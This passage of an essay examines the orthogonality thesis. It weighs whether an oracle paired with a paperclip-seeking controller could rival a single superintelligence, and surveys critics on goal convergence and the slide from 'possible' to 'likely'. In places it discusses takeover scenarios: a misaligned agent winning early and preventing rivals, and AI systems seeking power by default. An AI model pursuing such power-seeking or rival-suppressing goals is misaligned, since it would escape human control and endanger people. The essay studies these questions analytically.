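Christiano was more worried that researchers would misjudge the handicap. They can easily make a sloppy argument that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. In the toy model, this is the difference between a 1% chance and practically none.

### The cost of a separate controller

The combined system is unusual because its goal stays outside the part that does most of the thinking. *Orthogonality is expensive* (Beren, 2023) explains why this kind of separation tends to be inefficient. In a fully separated design, one component predicts the world, another scores the outcomes, and a planner uses both to choose an action. Engineers can replace any component without changing the others. The combined system is close to this design when the controller asks the oracle only for predictions and does the scoring and planning itself.

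Many trained systems separate their knowledge from their goals less cleanly, because planning every action from scratch takes a great deal of computation. Instead, they learn habits that work for one goal, and may learn only the facts that matter for it. Someone who has managed a steel mill for twenty years may know at a glance when to buy ore, without working through every possible outcome, but this habit would be no use for running a hospital. An oracle that has to serve any controller must keep knowledge that its present controller will never need, and can't rely much on habits that suit one goal.

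The later version of the essay distinguishes between designing an AI for any chosen goal and designing one AI that can switch between goals while it runs. The inefficiencies that Beren describes come from switching. A single superintelligence built to make paperclips could specialise in paperclips from the start, so the essay doesn't count against Bostrom's thesis. It does count against using the combined system as evidence for Yudkowsky's strong form, because that system would be less efficient than a single agent with the same goal.

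Beren gives no figures, and thinks the important question is how steeply the required resources rise with generality. In the simple worlds that Jin and colleagues studied, preparing for every goal took many times as much exploration as preparing for one. An oracle that answered only business questions would avoid some of this extra work, but it would serve fewer goals.

The controller adds a further delay. Suppose the oracle computes for 19 minutes per decision and the controller spends one minute asking questions and scoring the answers, while a single agent needs just the 19 minutes. The pair is then 95% as fast as the single agent, which would just meet Yudkowsky's standard. If better algorithms make the predictions ten times faster, the single agent needs 1.9 minutes and the pair needs 2.9, so the pair is 66% as fast. If the predictions become a hundred times faster, the pair is 16% as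 fast, and in Christiano's toy model it would have about a 3% chance against the single agent.

So a pair with a human-level controller can't meet Christiano's stricter standard if the controller's share of the work stays the same. Running the controller on faster hardware would help, since it could think faster without being more intelligent. Asking the oracle for whole plans would also help by giving the controller less to do, though a benevolent oracle would have more reason to refuse.

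The pair might avoid most of the overhead by asking the oracle to design a single superintelligence that wants paperclips. The delay would then occur only once. But this approach works only if an efficient agent of that kind is possible and the oracle is willing to design it, so the approach can't be used to prove the strong form.

Armstrong's argument doesn't require such efficiency. A pair that is 16% as fast as a single superintelligence might still easily be superhuman in his sense. The overhead matters when the pair has superintelligent rivals. Someone who believes in convergence might then accept that people could build a superintelligent agent that wants paperclips, but still expect more efficient agents with the favoured goals to defeat it.

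### Contrived and natural pairings

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor finds Bostrom's phrase "could in principle" ambiguous. She points out that an agent might exist for every combination of intelligence and goal even though some combinations are "much more natural and statistically likely than others". Taylor reads Yudkowsky's strong form as the claim that an agent's program should be about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a description of its goal, plus a constant.

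Taylor thinks this is false because some goals can reuse parts of the mind that holds them. A mind that already thinks with certain mathematical structures needs little extra code to value them. A goal about paperclips fits best into a mind of roughly human intelligence, which already divides the world into things like wire and paper. A much more intelligent mind might think in quite different concepts, and would need extra machinery to track what counts as a paperclip.

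In the combined system, the controller avoids this difficulty because it stays at the level where paperclips are a natural goal. But the oracle still has to translate its forecasts into the controller's terms, so it needs the extra machinery instead.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay by a writer known as lumpenspace, argues that this translation would be a handicap in a competition between superintelligences. The essay grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't make anyone moral, but denies that we should expect a system that keeps improving itself and reflects on what it is doing to keep a goal as thin as paperclips. It argues that, over time, agents that value intelligence for its own sake should outcompete agents that use it only as a means.

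The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser can also do research and acquire resources, since both would lead to more paperclips. The essay accepts this, but argues that it doesn't settle which kind of agent would survive repeated self-modification and surprises. The essay doesn't estimate how large the paperclip maximiser's disadvantage would be. Christiano's toy model suggests that a small disadvantage would matter only after many rounds of competition, and the essay recognises that there may be only one. An agent with a stupid goal might win early and then prevent any rivals from arising. The essay replies that keeping control would take constant thought, which is true, but the paperclip maximiser would have a strong reason to do that thinking.

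One commenter questioned whether selection favours intelligence at all, since ants are enormously successful. The commenter suggested that digital agents that need few resources, copy themselves quickly and steal useful tricks might outcompete very intelligent ones. The essayist replied that ants aren't competing to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants can adapt.

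*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic". Both works are compatible with the existence of the combined system. Fruit growers routinely graft pear branches onto quince roots, and the grafted trees bear fruit, but this doesn't show that a quince seed would ever grow into a pear tree. Similarly, a captive oracle with a paperclip controller would show that the pairing is possible, without showing that intelligence ever develops in that direction.

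A believer in convergence can therefore accept the pair and keep a claim about how minds develop. That claim is weaker than convergence as Armstrong defined it, which covers every superintelligence that humans design. Contrived pairings also need not be rare. People graft huge numbers of pear trees for the fruit, and they could attach unusual goals to an oracle for equally ordinary reasons.

### From "can" to "will"

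Critics complain that writers defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, then use it as a claim about what is likely. Writers may not notice that they have switched. In a comment on Arbital's article, Geraschenko (2016) called the thesis "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they try to use it.

Geraschenko applied the arguments to other kinds of agent, such as those with circular preferences, which prefer apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. There are a huge number of possible minds, so by the same reasoning some very powerful ones should have such preferences. Defenders had told Geraschenko that circular preferences don't count as goals. But intelligence may rule out other goals in ways that nobody has discovered yet. If defenders excluded each of those in turn, the thesis would be true by definition, and the interesting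 question would be which goals were left. A reply on the page pointed out that the important conclusions hold even if circular preferences are excluded, since a paperclip maximiser and a friendly AI would both remain possible.

Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" makes it easy to switch between two claims. It could mean that intelligence rules out very few goals, or that knowing how intelligent an agent is tells us almost nothing about what it probably wants. His arguments support the first claim, which doesn't imply the second. A die loaded to land on six 99% of the time can still land on any number, even though six is by far the most likely.

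*Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* disputes Belrose's view that the orthogonality thesis is trivial as a claim about possibility and false as a claim about how often goals and levels of intelligence occur together. The essay argues that people used to believe what the thesis denies. That shows the thesis was worth stating, but it doesn't make it informative about probabilities. One commenter asked how likely a misaligned AI is to kill us, and noted that the thesis doesn't let us work that out.

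The thesis can still support a modest conclusion. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, training a very capable AI "doesn't guarantee" that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power. If most possible goals would also lead an agent to seek power, then before releasing an AI, developers shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power. This conclusion requires some assumption about which goals are likely, but a much weaker one than assuming that all goals are equally likely.

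The oracle argument can be misused in the same way, because it describes what people could do, not what they probably will do. But the probability that the combined system has a terrible goal depends on who has access to an oracle, what they want, and whether the oracle will answer them. For a single superintelligence produced by training, that probability depends instead on how training shapes goals, which nobody understands well.
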